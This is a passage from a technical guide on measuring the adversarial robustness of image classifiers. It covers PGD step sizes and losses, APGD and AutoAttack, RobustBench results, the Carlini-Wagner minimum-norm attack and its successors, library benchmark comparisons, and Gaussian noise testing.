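| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, strongest | 8/255 | 2/255 | 20 | 5ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST, as in training | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 1.3ε |
| *Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, short | 8/255 | 0.8/255 | 20 | 2ε |
| *Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, long | 8/255 | 0.8/255 | 100 | 10ε |

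The 40-step MNIST attack is too short by this rule, which may be part of the reason that 100 steps found more errors.

More steps do not make up for a poor step size. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps at seven fixed step sizes between ε/100 and 2ε. The loss usually levelled off after a few steps, below the value their own method reached. Only very small step sizes delayed this, and they did not give better results in the end. The number of steps alone is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength.

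They also compared step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on 43 models, with and without momentum, which carries part of the previous step over into the next. Momentum with a step of ε/4 found the most errors on more models than any other version, so it is a reasonable first choice, with ε/10 as a second run. The 2ε step worked best mainly on models with gradient masking, so if it beats the others, the model being tested may have masked gradients.

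A plot of the average loss after each step shows where extra effort should go. If the loss is still rising at the last step, the attack needs more steps. If it is flat, a different step size, more restarts or another loss is likely to help more. Many restarts can work, but they take a lot of computation. One CIFAR-10 defence had a published robust accuracy of 52.81%, measured with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, or 36,000 gradient computations per picture. AutoAttack reached 52.84% on the same model with far less computation.

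### Choosing the loss

PGD usually raises the cross-entropy loss, and this can fail when a model is very confident. The gradient of cross-entropy is

∇ₓJ = −(1 − p_y)∇ₓz_y + Σ pᵢ∇ₓzᵢ,

where z are the logits, p the probabilities, y the correct class, and the sum runs over the wrong classes. If p_y is almost 1, every other probability is almost 0 and so is the whole gradient. PGD uses only the sign, so a tiny gradient does no harm until the computer rounds it to zero.

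If the correct class leads every other class by 120 logits, the wrong classes have probabilities near e⁻¹²⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻⁵³. That is too small for the 32-bit numbers most networks use, so every gradient entry becomes exactly zero and the attack never moves from its starting point. Dividing all logits by 10 changes no prediction but reduces the lead to 12, which gives the attack a usable gradient.

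Croce and Hein found this fault in a CIFAR-10 model that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019. Its clean accuracy was 81.30%. An attack on the cross-entropy loss lowered accuracy only to 79.67%, so the model seemed almost immune, but an attack on a different loss lowered it to 41.16%. On a model from Pang and colleagues, the same change of loss lowered robust accuracy from 89.48% to 0.00%.

One alternative is the margin loss that Carlini and Wagner introduced, the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. It is positive exactly when the model misclassifies the picture. But its size still depends on the scale of the logits, so extreme scaling could in principle hide errors from it too. Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the margin by another difference of logits:

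DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit).

If the correct class has a logit of 8 and the next two classes have 5 and 2, the DLR loss is −(8 − 5)/(8 − 2) = −0.5. Multiplying all logits by 10 leaves it at −0.5. The formula needs at least three classes, so a tester with a two-class model has to use the margin loss instead. The version for targeted attacks needs at least four.

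On each of the 43 models, the margin loss was at most 5 points better than DLR, and on some it was up to 21 points worse. The choice of loss matters less on a model without masking. Mądry and colleagues measured 46.8% accuracy on their CIFAR-10 model with 30 steps on the margin loss, and 45.8% with 20 steps on cross-entropy.

### APGD: automatic step sizes

Auto-PGD (APGD), also from Croce and Hein, sets the step size automatically, so the tester doesn't have to choose it. It starts with a step of 2ε, large enough to move any pixel from one limit to the other, and halves the step when progress slows. Early steps explore the whole allowed region, and later ones refine the best point found. Each update combines 75% of the new step with 25% of the previous movement.

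The method reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, APGD halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found has not improved since then.

Each time the search halves the step size, it resumes from the image with the highest loss so far. At ε = 8/255, the step size starts at 16 grey levels and can shrink to a sixteenth of a grey level. The tester chooses only the number of steps. The timing of the checkpoints depends on that number, so a longer run also spends more steps exploring.

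With the cross-entropy loss, APGD found more errors than the best of six fixed-step versions on 32 of the 43 models. Average robust accuracy with APGD was only slightly lower, at 54.00% against 54.84% for the fixed-step version that was most often the best. Switching APGD from cross-entropy to DLR had a much larger effect than controlling the step size, lowering the average to 48.53%.

### AutoAttack

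AutoAttack counts a picture as robust only if it survives all four of its attacks:

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss, untargeted, with 100 steps.
- APGD on the targeted DLR loss, with 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
- The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), a minimum-norm attack, again with 100 steps for each of nine classes.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's scores but no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

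The nine target classes are the incorrect classes with the highest scores on the original picture. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so all nine incorrect ones are targets.

The four attacks fail on different models. Croce and Hein compared each attack's result with the best result on the same model. At worst, APGD on cross-entropy overestimated accuracy under attack by 89 percentage points, Square Attack by 70 and FAB by 59. Targeted APGD was never off by more than 12 points, which makes it the best single choice when computing time is short. On MNIST, however, Square Attack usually found the most errors.

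AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 models from published defences. The exception was the model tested with 180 restarts, where the two figures differed by 0.03 points. The drop was larger than 10 points for 13 models. One of them, from *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, fell from a reported 58.6% to 29.35%.

Some defences add randomness to the classifier, so the same picture can get different predictions. For these, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients before each APGD step. They left out FAB because its perturbations end so close to the decision boundary that a small random change can undo them. All nine reported accuracies fell, one from 52.8% to 26.3%.

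On models without gradient masking, most of AutoAttack's four-part sequence adds little. Pan found that FAB and Square Attack caused no errors on the 2026 CIFAR-10 models beyond those APGD had already caused. Testers also save time by using fewer images. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran AutoAttack on 1,024 validation images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of the CIFAR test images and left out FAB, and its accuracies were about half a percentage point higher than those published for the same models.

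Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim that it finds every error. AutoAttack uses the same settings for every model, so an attack designed around a particular defence can find more errors.

### The best current results

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists AutoAttack results next to the "best known" robust accuracy, which is lower if another attack has found more errors. The difference can be large. A CIFAR-10 network with the unusual k-winners-take-all activation function had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced it to 18.50%, and one run of APGD with 30 restarts of Square Attack reduced it to 7.40%.

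In April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 model at a perturbation limit of 8/255 had a best known robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. It is a very large convolutional network trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. The original model by Mądry and colleagues ranked 79th, with a robust accuracy of 44.04%.

MeanSparse, a variant of the leading model, scored higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28%. It adds an operation that suppresses small variations inside the network, which interferes with the gradients. When testers replaced the operation with a smoother one for the gradient computation, APGD reduced the score to 73.10%. A MeanSparse model on the RobustBench list for CIFAR-100 fell in the same way, from 44.78% to 42.25%.

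*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the top AutoAttack results for two other settings. Both are from MeanSparse models, so they may also be two or three points too high.

| Dataset | Norm and ε | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Measured with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | best known attack |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% | best known attack |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | AutoAttack |
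| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | AutoAttack |

The newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, as Bunzel points out, so the leaderboard may lag behind the research. Bunzel also compared the listed models with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. The robust models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

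### When ten steps are not enough

The top RobustBench models were adversarially trained. Most pretrained vision models were not, and a short PGD run can badly overstate their robustness. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far robust accuracy falls when the same attack runs for longer. "Budget" in the title refers to attack effort, while ε stays fixed.

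The study tested 42 vision encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of features. It kept each encoder's parameters frozen and trained a linear classifier on its features to recognise 100 ImageNet classes. Of the 994 test pictures, it counted only those classified correctly before the attack, which left between 851 and 975 for each encoder.

The ℓ2 budget, ε, was 0.25. On a 224 by 224 picture, that is about a sixth of a grey level per colour value if spread evenly. The budget was kept this small because at larger ones, so few pictures were still classified correctly after even ten steps that the results no longer showed a difference between the encoders.

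For each picture, they ran PGD with five restarts at each of two step sizes, ε/4 and ε/10, also tried a one-step perturbation, and kept the worst result. The attack tried to lower the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the class that came second on the clean picture. A picture survived if its margin stayed positive.

ViT-B/16, a widely used vision transformer, kept 60.1% of its correct classifications under 10-step PGD and 8.4% under 200-step PGD. DINO ViT-S/16, a smaller transformer trained without labels, lost only 2.0 points between 10 and 200 steps. Of the 42 encoders, 17 lost at least 20 points.

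The ten-step survival rate did not predict which encoders would collapse. Its rank correlation with the later loss was −0.006, where 1 means that both put the encoders in the same order and 0 means that they are unrelated. The encoder with the best ten-step result could therefore fail under a longer attack.

#### Drift

Huang and colleagues found a better predictor in numbers that a ten-step test already produces. They call it drift:

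drift = (fall in margin under PGD − fall in margin under one step) / L.

L is how much the margin would fall if it were linear, as predicted from its gradient at the clean image. Under an ℓ2 budget of ε, L equals ε times the length of that gradient. Dividing by L makes it possible to compare encoders whose logits have different scales.

Suppose a picture has a margin of 6 and the gradient predicts a fall of 4. One step lowers the margin by 3, and ten PGD steps lower it by 5. The picture is still classified correctly, with a margin of 1, and its drift is (5 − 3)/4 = 0.5. If 200 steps lower the margin by 6.4, the drift rises to 0.85 and the picture is misclassified. Another picture could also have a margin of 1 after ten steps but a drift near zero, because a single step lowered its margin almost as much as ten did. More steps are less likely to lower that picture's margin much further.

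The median drift after ten steps had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the loss between 10 and 200 steps, probably because high drift marks pictures for which the first gradient is a poor guide. In 600 saved perturbations from six encoders, drift closely tracked the part of the gain that came from moving at right angles to the first gradient. Ten steps may be too few to complete that change of direction.

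Drift can show which models need the 200-step test, which takes about twenty times as much computation as the ten-step test. If a tester has time to run 200 steps on only 11 of the 42 encoders and picks the 11 with the highest drift, all 11 are among the 17 that lose at least 20 points. Picking the 11 with the highest ten-step survival finds 5 of the 17, about as many as picking at random.

#### How far the result extends

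The correlation was 0.882 on 11 encoders held out from the main analysis and 0.819 under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.375/255. But many of the 42 encoders are closely related, so Huang and colleagues resampled whole families of models, which gave a 95% interval of 0.423 to 0.945 for the main correlation. Drift is clearly informative, but the strength of the correlation is uncertain.

Even with automatic step sizes, the results depended on the number of steps. Under APGD on the cross-entropy loss, the accuracy of one ConvNeXt model, a modern convolutional network, fell from 55.5% at 10 steps to 28.0% at 100. Two hundred steps seem to be enough for ranking these encoders, since their losses ranked almost the same under a 500-step attack (a correlation of 0.996). But 200 steps still miss some errors. In a separate check, ViT-B/16's accuracy fell from 8.2% at 200 steps to 5.9% at 500.

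Four adversarially trained encoders lost no accuracy when the attack went from 10 to 200 steps, mainly because their margins were much larger relative to L. But an ε of 0.25 is a mild test for such models. At the ε they were trained for, more steps can still lower accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, for example, lost 4.2 points between 7 and 20 steps.

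## Carlini-Wagner: searching for the smallest change that causes an error

PGD looks for an error within a fixed ε. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the nearest error, whatever its distance:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to C(x + δ) = t and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i.

Here C is the predicted class and t is the target class. Carlini and Wagner considered only targeted attacks, but most libraries also offer an untargeted version. Gradient descent cannot handle the first condition, because the predicted class jumps between labels and has no useful gradient. Szegedy and colleagues had replaced the condition with a cross-entropy term added to the distance. Carlini and Wagner kept this approach and tested which loss, which method of keeping pixels valid and which optimiser gave the smallest perturbations.

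### The objective

They replaced the condition with a function f that is zero or less exactly when the classifier predicts t. The version they chose is the gap between the highest other logit and the target's logit:

f(x′) = max( max{zᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t} − z_t(x′), −κ ).

With κ = 0, f equals the gap while another class scores higher than the target class, and stays at zero once the target class scores highest. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, a 2019 review, points out that this flat part is useful because only the distance is left to minimise after the label changes. Cross-entropy would keep falling as confidence in the target class increased.

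To keep pixel values valid, the attack sets each one to ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1) and searches over w instead of δ. The tanh function always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel always lies between 0 and 1. The full ℓ2 attack is then

minimise over w: ‖½(tanh(w) + 1) − x‖₂² + c · f(½(tanh(w) + 1)).

The first term is the squared ℓ2 distance from the original picture, and the constant c sets how much weight causing an error gets relative to staying close. In the untargeted version, f becomes the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes, again with a floor of −κ.

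Carlini and Wagner compared tanh with two kinds of clipping. Clipping after every step interferes with optimisers that use momentum. Clipping inside the objective can leave a pixel stuck beyond the limit, where its gradient is zero. With the logit gap as the loss, clipping after every step did about as well as tanh, and clipping inside the objective gave distances 12 to 24% longer.

In the tanh version, pixels that are exactly black or white would have an infinite starting value of w, so code has to rescale the pixel values slightly. Very dark and very bright pixels also respond slowly to changes in w. Raising w by 0.5 moves a mid-grey pixel by about 59 grey levels, but a pixel at 0.01 by only about 4.

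Carlini and Wagner searched with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each variable. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum produced equally good solutions but took much longer.

### Why c needs a search

A linear example shows how c affects the search. Suppose the target class's logit is m below the highest logit, and moving in the best direction closes this gap by g per unit of ℓ2 distance. The nearest error is then at distance m/g. Until the gap closes, the objective at distance d is d² + c(m − gd), which is smallest at d = cg/2. The search reaches the error only if cg/2 is at least m/g, so c must be at least 2m/g².

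| Picture | Gap m | g | Nearest error | Smallest c that works | Result with c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.17 | error found at 0.5 |
| B | 12 | 4 | 3.0 | 1.5 | stops at 2.0, still 4 logits behind |

With c fixed at 1, the attack fails on picture B, the picture whose nearest error is farther away. A fixed c can therefore make a robust model look even more robust. The right c also depends on the scale of the logits. If a model's logits are 100 times larger, the required c is 100 times smaller.

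A c that is too large does no harm in the linear case, but in a real network it makes the first steps move towards any error, regardless of distance, and the search then often ends at a worse solution. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1, it always succeeded but found larger perturbations.

They therefore use binary search to find the smallest c that works, lowering c after a success and raising it after a failure. The resulting distance was within 5% of the distance for the best c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases.

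### The test of seven losses

Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of f, with 20 binary-search steps on c and 10,000 Adam iterations for each value. That is 200,000 gradient computations per picture. These are the MNIST results for random target classes, using tanh:

| Loss | Success rate | Mean distance of successes |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 100% | 4.35 |
| Gap between probabilities | 44% | 3.22 |
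| Gap between probabilities, smoothed | 44% | 3.47 |
| 0.5 minus the target's probability | 55% | 4.03 |
| Logarithm of the target's probability | 100% | 3.58 |
| Gap between logits | 100% | 3.47 |
| Gap between logits, smoothed | 100% | 3.53 |

Among the losses that always succeeded, the logit gap gave the shortest mean distance. The gap between probabilities has a shorter mean, but that mean leaves out the 56% of cases in which it failed. The paper's main MNIST results give a mean of 1.76 for random targets, so the distances in this test are useful only for comparing the losses.

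Carlini and Wagner say the best and worst losses differ by a factor of three and call cross-entropy the worst. Their figures support the large difference, but not the claim that cross-entropy is the worst. It never failed in these tests, and it gave distances about 25% longer than those from the logit gap. Three losses based directly on probabilities failed most often.

These losses fail because no single value of c suits the whole search. Between the original picture and the adversarial example, the target class's logit rises almost in a straight line, while its probability barely moves at first and then climbs steeply. In Carlini and Wagner's example, the average gradient of the loss was about 2⁻²⁰ near the original and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. A c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large by the end. For the fourth loss in the table, the average c was about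 a million.

### What controls the size of the perturbation

The tester does not choose ε, but several other settings affect the distance the attack returns. The number of steps, the learning rate and the number of searches over c determine how close the result comes to the true minimum. Their defaults differ enormously:

| Source | Searches over c | Steps per search | Total steps | Learning rate |
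|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's test of losses | 20 | 10,000 | 200,000 | not compared here |
| ARES | 4 | 200 | 800 | 0.2 |
| Torchattacks | none (c = 1) | 50 | 50 | 0.01 |

ARES is a library from THU-ML, a machine-learning group at Tsinghua University. According to its documentation, Torchattacks leaves out the binary search to save time. Carlini and Wagner found that 92% of the time, Adam came within 5% of its final result in 1,000 steps, so 10,000 steps are usually unnecessary, but 50 steps at a single value of c are a much weaker test.

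The confidence parameter κ sets how far the target class's logit must exceed the highest other logit before f stops falling. With κ = 0, the result lies only just past the decision boundary. A larger κ produces a more confident error, but farther from the original image. κ should therefore be 0 when the aim is to measure the distance to the nearest error, and *DASH* (2025) describes 0 as the usual choice.

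Examples that cause confident errors are useful for attacking a model whose gradients the tester cannot use. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST models on separate halves of the data and tested whether examples made for one also fooled the other. The success rate rose steadily with κ and was close to 100% at κ = 20. These κ values don't carry over to other models, because κ is measured in logits, whose scale varies between models.

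Some recent studies set the attack's strength in ways that do not reliably control the perturbation's size. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) varies the number of binary-search steps, then measures the ℓ2 distances. Extra steps can make failed attacks succeed, but they can also shrink perturbations already found. Measuring the distances is essential because a stronger attack need not produce larger changes.

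*Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, defines four severity levels. From the first to the fourth, c rises from 0.1 to 2 and the number of steps from 100 to 400, but the learning rate falls from 0.001 to 0.0001. An Adam step usually changes w by no more than about the learning rate, so a mid-grey pixel can move roughly 13 grey levels over all the steps at the lowest severity and 5 at the highest.

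The study's printed algorithm has a more basic problem. It minimises the change in the model's internal representation of the picture, which an attack should maximise. Both terms of the objective start at zero, so code written as printed would never change the picture. The missing minus sign may be only a misprint, but a tester who copies the algorithm needs to correct it.

### Rounding to 8 bits

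The attack treats pixel values as continuous, but an 8-bit image can store only whole grey levels. Rounding to those levels rarely matters for an FGSM perturbation of 0.1, but it can undo a Carlini-Wagner perturbation, which is much smaller and leaves the image close to the decision boundary.

On ImageNet, the mean ℓ2 distance for untargeted errors was 0.32. Carlini and Wagner's network took images of 299 by 299 pixels. If the perturbation were spread evenly over an image of that size, each value would change by only 0.16 of a grey level, and rounding to whole levels would remove the perturbation. Real perturbations are uneven, so rounding leaves some of the changes in place.

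Carlini and Wagner round the pixel values of each result. If the rounded image no longer causes the error, they change one pixel value at a time until it does. This repair never failed in their experiments, and their success rates are for the rounded images. A tester who skips the repair should at least round the images, classify them again and then measure their distance from the originals.

### The ℓ0 and ℓ∞ versions

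The ℓ0 version minimises the number of pixels changed. Counting pixels gives no useful gradient, so the attack runs the ℓ2 version repeatedly. After each run, it excludes from further changes the pixel that contributes least to the error, estimating each contribution by multiplying the pixel's change by its gradient. It stops when the ℓ2 attack can no longer cause an error with the remaining pixels. On CIFAR-10, the attack reached a random target class by changing 13 pixels on average.

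The ℓ∞ norm is hard to minimise by gradient descent because its gradient affects only the pixel with the largest change. The search can reduce the change to one pixel while the change to another grows, then reverse the two. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change that exceeds a threshold τ, which starts at 1 and falls by 10% each time the attack brings all changes below it.

This version was not always the best attack, even in Carlini and Wagner's own tests. For the easiest target class on CIFAR-10, its mean distance was 0.0092, while repeated gradient-sign steps reached 0.0078. The ℓ2 attack clearly beat DeepFool, an earlier attack that repeatedly approximates the network as linear. Its mean distance for the easiest class was 0.17, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool.

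### The defeat of defensive distillation

The attack became well known because it broke defensive distillation, one of the most promising defences of the time. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues had reported that this defence reduced the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

Defensive distillation trains two networks of the same design. The first learns from the ordinary labels, with its logits divided by a temperature T before the softmax. The second learns to match the first network's probabilities at the same temperature. The developer then uses the second network with T = 1.

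The second network learns logits about T times larger, so that it can still produce confident probabilities when they are divided by T during training. Carlini and Wagner found that the logits' absolute values summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100. Without the division, the softmax becomes so confident that most gradients of the cross-entropy loss round to zero, which can also stop PGD.

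The logit gap avoids the softmax, and the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on every picture. For random target classes, distillation raised the mean ℓ2 distance from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no value. The 80% increase on CIFAR-10 is not negligible, but 0.60 is only about 2.8 grey levels per value if spread evenly.

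Carlini and Wagner also trained MNIST models at distillation temperatures from 1 to 100. Earlier attacks failed more often as the temperature rose, but the distance to the nearest error found by their own attack had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05).

In a second experiment, Carlini and Wagner made high-confidence adversarial examples on an ordinary model and tested them on the distilled one, which required no gradients from the distilled model. At κ = 40, nearly all of the examples transferred. They recommend this as a separate test for any new defence because it can reveal errors that a masked gradient hides.

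### Reading the distances

For each picture on which it succeeds, the attack returns a distance that is an upper bound on the true minimum. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of pictures with distances above ε, counting failed attacks as robust at every ε. Suppose an untargeted attack on five pictures returns distances of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and fails on the fifth. Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 is then 2/5, or 40%, and the mean distance of the successes is 0.375. If a weaker attack also fails on the fourth picture, the mean drops to 0.2, which makes the weaker attack look better. The median over all five pictures, with failures counted as infinitely far away, is 0.4 for both attacks.

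Distances measured in one norm give a poor estimate of robust accuracy in another. For example, the largest pixel change in an adversarial example found by an ℓ2 attack is a valid upper bound on the smallest ℓ∞ distance that causes an error, but the bound is usually loose because the attack doesn't minimize that change.

On very small networks, a solver can find the exact smallest change that causes an error. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) used the solver Reluplex to search for this minimum, starting from Carlini-Wagner results for ten digits with nine target classes each. Some searches ran out of time even at this scale. For most image classifiers, the only practical way to check a Carlini-Wagner result is to run other attacks and see whether they find smaller changes.

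### Two attacks called "CW"

Many papers use "CW" for a different procedure, PGD with the logit-gap loss in place of cross-entropy. This attack has a fixed budget ε and a step size, and its result is the classifier's accuracy under attack. Mądry and colleagues used the name this way for their 30-step attack on CIFAR-10. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026), which works with ℓ∞ budgets, likewise introduces CW to remedy the vanishing gradients of cross-entropy.

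A paper's settings usually show which attack it ran. A paper that gives c, κ and a number of binary-search steps, and reports distances, probably used the original Carlini-Wagner attack. A column headed "CW" in a table of accuracies at ℓ∞ 8/255 almost certainly refers to PGD with a different loss. Those accuracies can show whether the choice of loss matters, but they don't measure how far away the nearest errors are.

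### Faster and stronger successors

Carlini and Wagner's attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ℓ2 attacks, mainly because it repeats the whole search for several values of c. Later minimum-norm attacks don't need c because they control the distance directly.

*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) introduced DDN. At each step, the attack moves along the gradient and then rescales the perturbation to a chosen length. If the current image causes an error, DDN shortens the perturbation slightly for the next step, and otherwise lengthens it slightly. The perturbation therefore moves back and forth across the decision boundary while its direction improves. DDN reached distances comparable to those of the best ℓ2 attacks in far fewer iterations, and won the untargeted category of a 2018 competition.

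Pintor, Roli and colleagues extended this idea to the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021). Their attack, FMN, alternates between adjusting the distance limit ε and the perturbation. According to *HO-FMN* (2024), the search starts with no limit, so it can find an error at any distance, then reduces ε for as long as the picture remains misclassified.

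*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) presents an attack, often called the Brendel-Bethge attack, that starts from a distant picture the model already assigns to another class, rather than from the original. A binary search between the two finds a point on the decision boundary. The attack then follows the boundary towards the original, using the gradient of the logit gap to estimate which way the boundary runs. Gradients are more likely to be useful at the boundary than near the original picture, where they may be masked.

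They compared untargeted attacks on six models, using 1,000 pictures for each. To make the comparison fair, they tried up to 96 combinations of settings for Carlini-Wagner, with five repetitions each. The median ℓ2 distances were:

| Model | Carlini-Wagner | DDN | Brendel-Bethge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 3.24 | 1.59 | 1.15 |
| MNIST, provable defence | 2.78 | 1.95 | 1.62 |
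| MNIST, defensive distillation | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| ImageNet at 64 by 64, logit pairing | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

On the first model, a tester using only Carlini-Wagner would report 50% robust accuracy at ε = 3.24, although changes of 1.15 or less can cause errors on half the pictures. Brendel-Bethge's median distance was also 42% shorter on the provable defence, but only 2 to 10% shorter on the other four models. Carlini-Wagner beat DDN on both ImageNet models. The best attack depends on the model, so the safest procedure is to run several and keep the shortest distance for each picture.

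### AttackBench and the differences between libraries

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. Each attack could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per picture, enough for about 1,000 ordinary steps. For fixed-budget attacks such as APGD, the benchmark searched for the smallest ε that caused an error, so every attack produced a distance.

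Their optimality score compares the distance an attack finds for each picture with the shortest distance that any attack found for it. Suppose the shortest distances for two pictures are 0.2 and 0.6, and the attack being scored finds 0.3 and 0.6. The shortest distances average 0.40, and the attack's distances average 0.45. An attack that found nothing up to 0.6 would count as 0.60, so the score is (0.60 − 0.45)/(0.60 − 0.40), or 75%. A score of 100% means that no other attack found a shorter distance for any picture.

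DDN and APGD led the ℓ2 ranking on CIFAR-10 with an average of 92.9%. Carlini-Wagner's scores depended heavily on the library:

| ℓ2 attack and library | Undefended | Certified defence | Confidence-calibrated training | k-winners-take-all | Adversarial training, 2023 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN, Foolbox | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 83.2 | 96.6 | 92.9 |
| CW, Adversarial Library | 96.0 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 94.4 | 81.8 |
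| CW, Foolbox | 95.8 | 58.3 | 77.0 | 67.3 | 94.4 | 78.6 |
| CW, CleverHans | 95.5 | 44.0 | 95.2 | 61.2 | 95.5 | 78.3 |
| CW, ART | 84.8 | 46.6 | 88.6 | 58.0 | 68.8 | 69.4 |
| CW, Torchattacks | 65.3 | 60.3 | 44.8 | 69.3 | 84.4 | 64.8 |

On the undefended model and the recent adversarially trained one, the best Carlini-Wagner implementations came within about 2 points of DDN. They fell much further behind on the certified and k-winners-take-all models. But 2,000 passes are only 0.5% of the 400,000 that 20 searches of 10,000 steps would take, so the ranking doesn't show the best the attack can do.

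ART scores lower because its version computes the gradients of the two logits separately, so it needs two backward passes per step and can take fewer steps within the limit. On the 2023 model, ART found an error for only 61.2% of pictures and Torchattacks for 72.9%. With no limit on distance, an attack should succeed on practically every picture, so both versions missed many errors that they should have found.

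An attack with a high success rate does not necessarily find small perturbations. The Adversarial Library's ℓ∞ version of Carlini-Wagner succeeded on every picture against the confidence-calibrated model, but scored only 0.6% because its perturbations were far larger than necessary. ART's version scored 61.7% on the same model.

Other attacks' scores also differed between implementations. Under the ℓ1 norm on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% with its original code and about 26% in ART. ART runs five restarts by default and used up the allowed passes before trying smaller budgets. On ImageNet under ℓ2, the original APGD code scored 36.2% and the Adversarial Library's version scored 95.9%. The original used cross-entropy, while the library used the DLR loss by default.

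Brendel and colleagues' attack was the best in its own paper but among the worst in AttackBench, with an average ℓ2 score of 30.9%. Judging by the logs, the search seems to have failed at the start. On the undefended model, Foolbox's version made 634 forward passes and no backward passes, so it never computed a gradient. It succeeded on 5.4% of pictures, about the share that such a model gets wrong without any attack. The result is therefore weak evidence about the method itself.

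Cinà and colleagues also found crashes and indexing errors in several libraries. Nearly all of the highest-ranked attacks normalise the gradient, so its size does not determine the step length, and none of the top attacks in each norm uses a fixed step size. The original Carlini-Wagner attack does not explicitly normalise the gradient or vary the step size, although its optimiser, Adam, has a similar effect.

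More recent rankings place later attacks above Carlini-Wagner. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) reports that σ-zero (an ℓ0 attack), DDN, PDPGD and APGD consistently perform best. PDPGD, a minimum-norm attack, adjusts the weight between distance and error during a single run, whereas Carlini-Wagner needs a new run for each value of c.

In 2026, Scionis and colleagues built their ensembles from seven attacks that did not include Carlini-Wagner. They added a minimum-norm version of APGD, which shrinks ε after finding an error and enlarges it otherwise, so it no longer needs a separate run for each ε.

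Carlini-Wagner remains common in applied work. For example, *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) uses it alongside a single-step attack to test a model that assesses medical scans. When computing time is short, DDN or FMN is a better first choice for a new ℓ2 measurement. Carlini-Wagner with a proper search over c is still worth adding because it sometimes finds smaller perturbations, as it did on both of Brendel and colleagues' ImageNet models.

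## Gaussian noise: how often random changes cause errors

Unlike the three attacks, the Gaussian noise test involves no search. It adds an independent random number to every pixel value and counts how often the classifier gets the picture wrong:

x′ = clip(x + δ), where each δᵢ is an independent draw from N(0, σ²).

N(0, σ²) is the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. About a third of the changes are larger than σ in either direction, and about one in twenty is larger than 2σ.

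### Running the test

Suppose σ is 0.1 and three pixel values are 0.50, 0.02 and 0.97. If the draws are +0.12, −0.07 and +0.05, the new values after clipping are 0.62, 0 and 1. The tester runs the classifier on the noisy picture, records whether the label is correct, and repeats this with new draws. Using the same draws for every model helps when comparing them, because differences in their results then can't come from different noise.

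One noise draw per picture is usually enough to measure accuracy at a given σ over a whole test set. With 10,000 pictures and an accuracy near 70%, the 95% margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points. Estimating the error rate for a single picture takes many draws. If the true rate is 1%, 1,000 draws produce about ten errors. If 1,000 draws produce none, the tester can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%.

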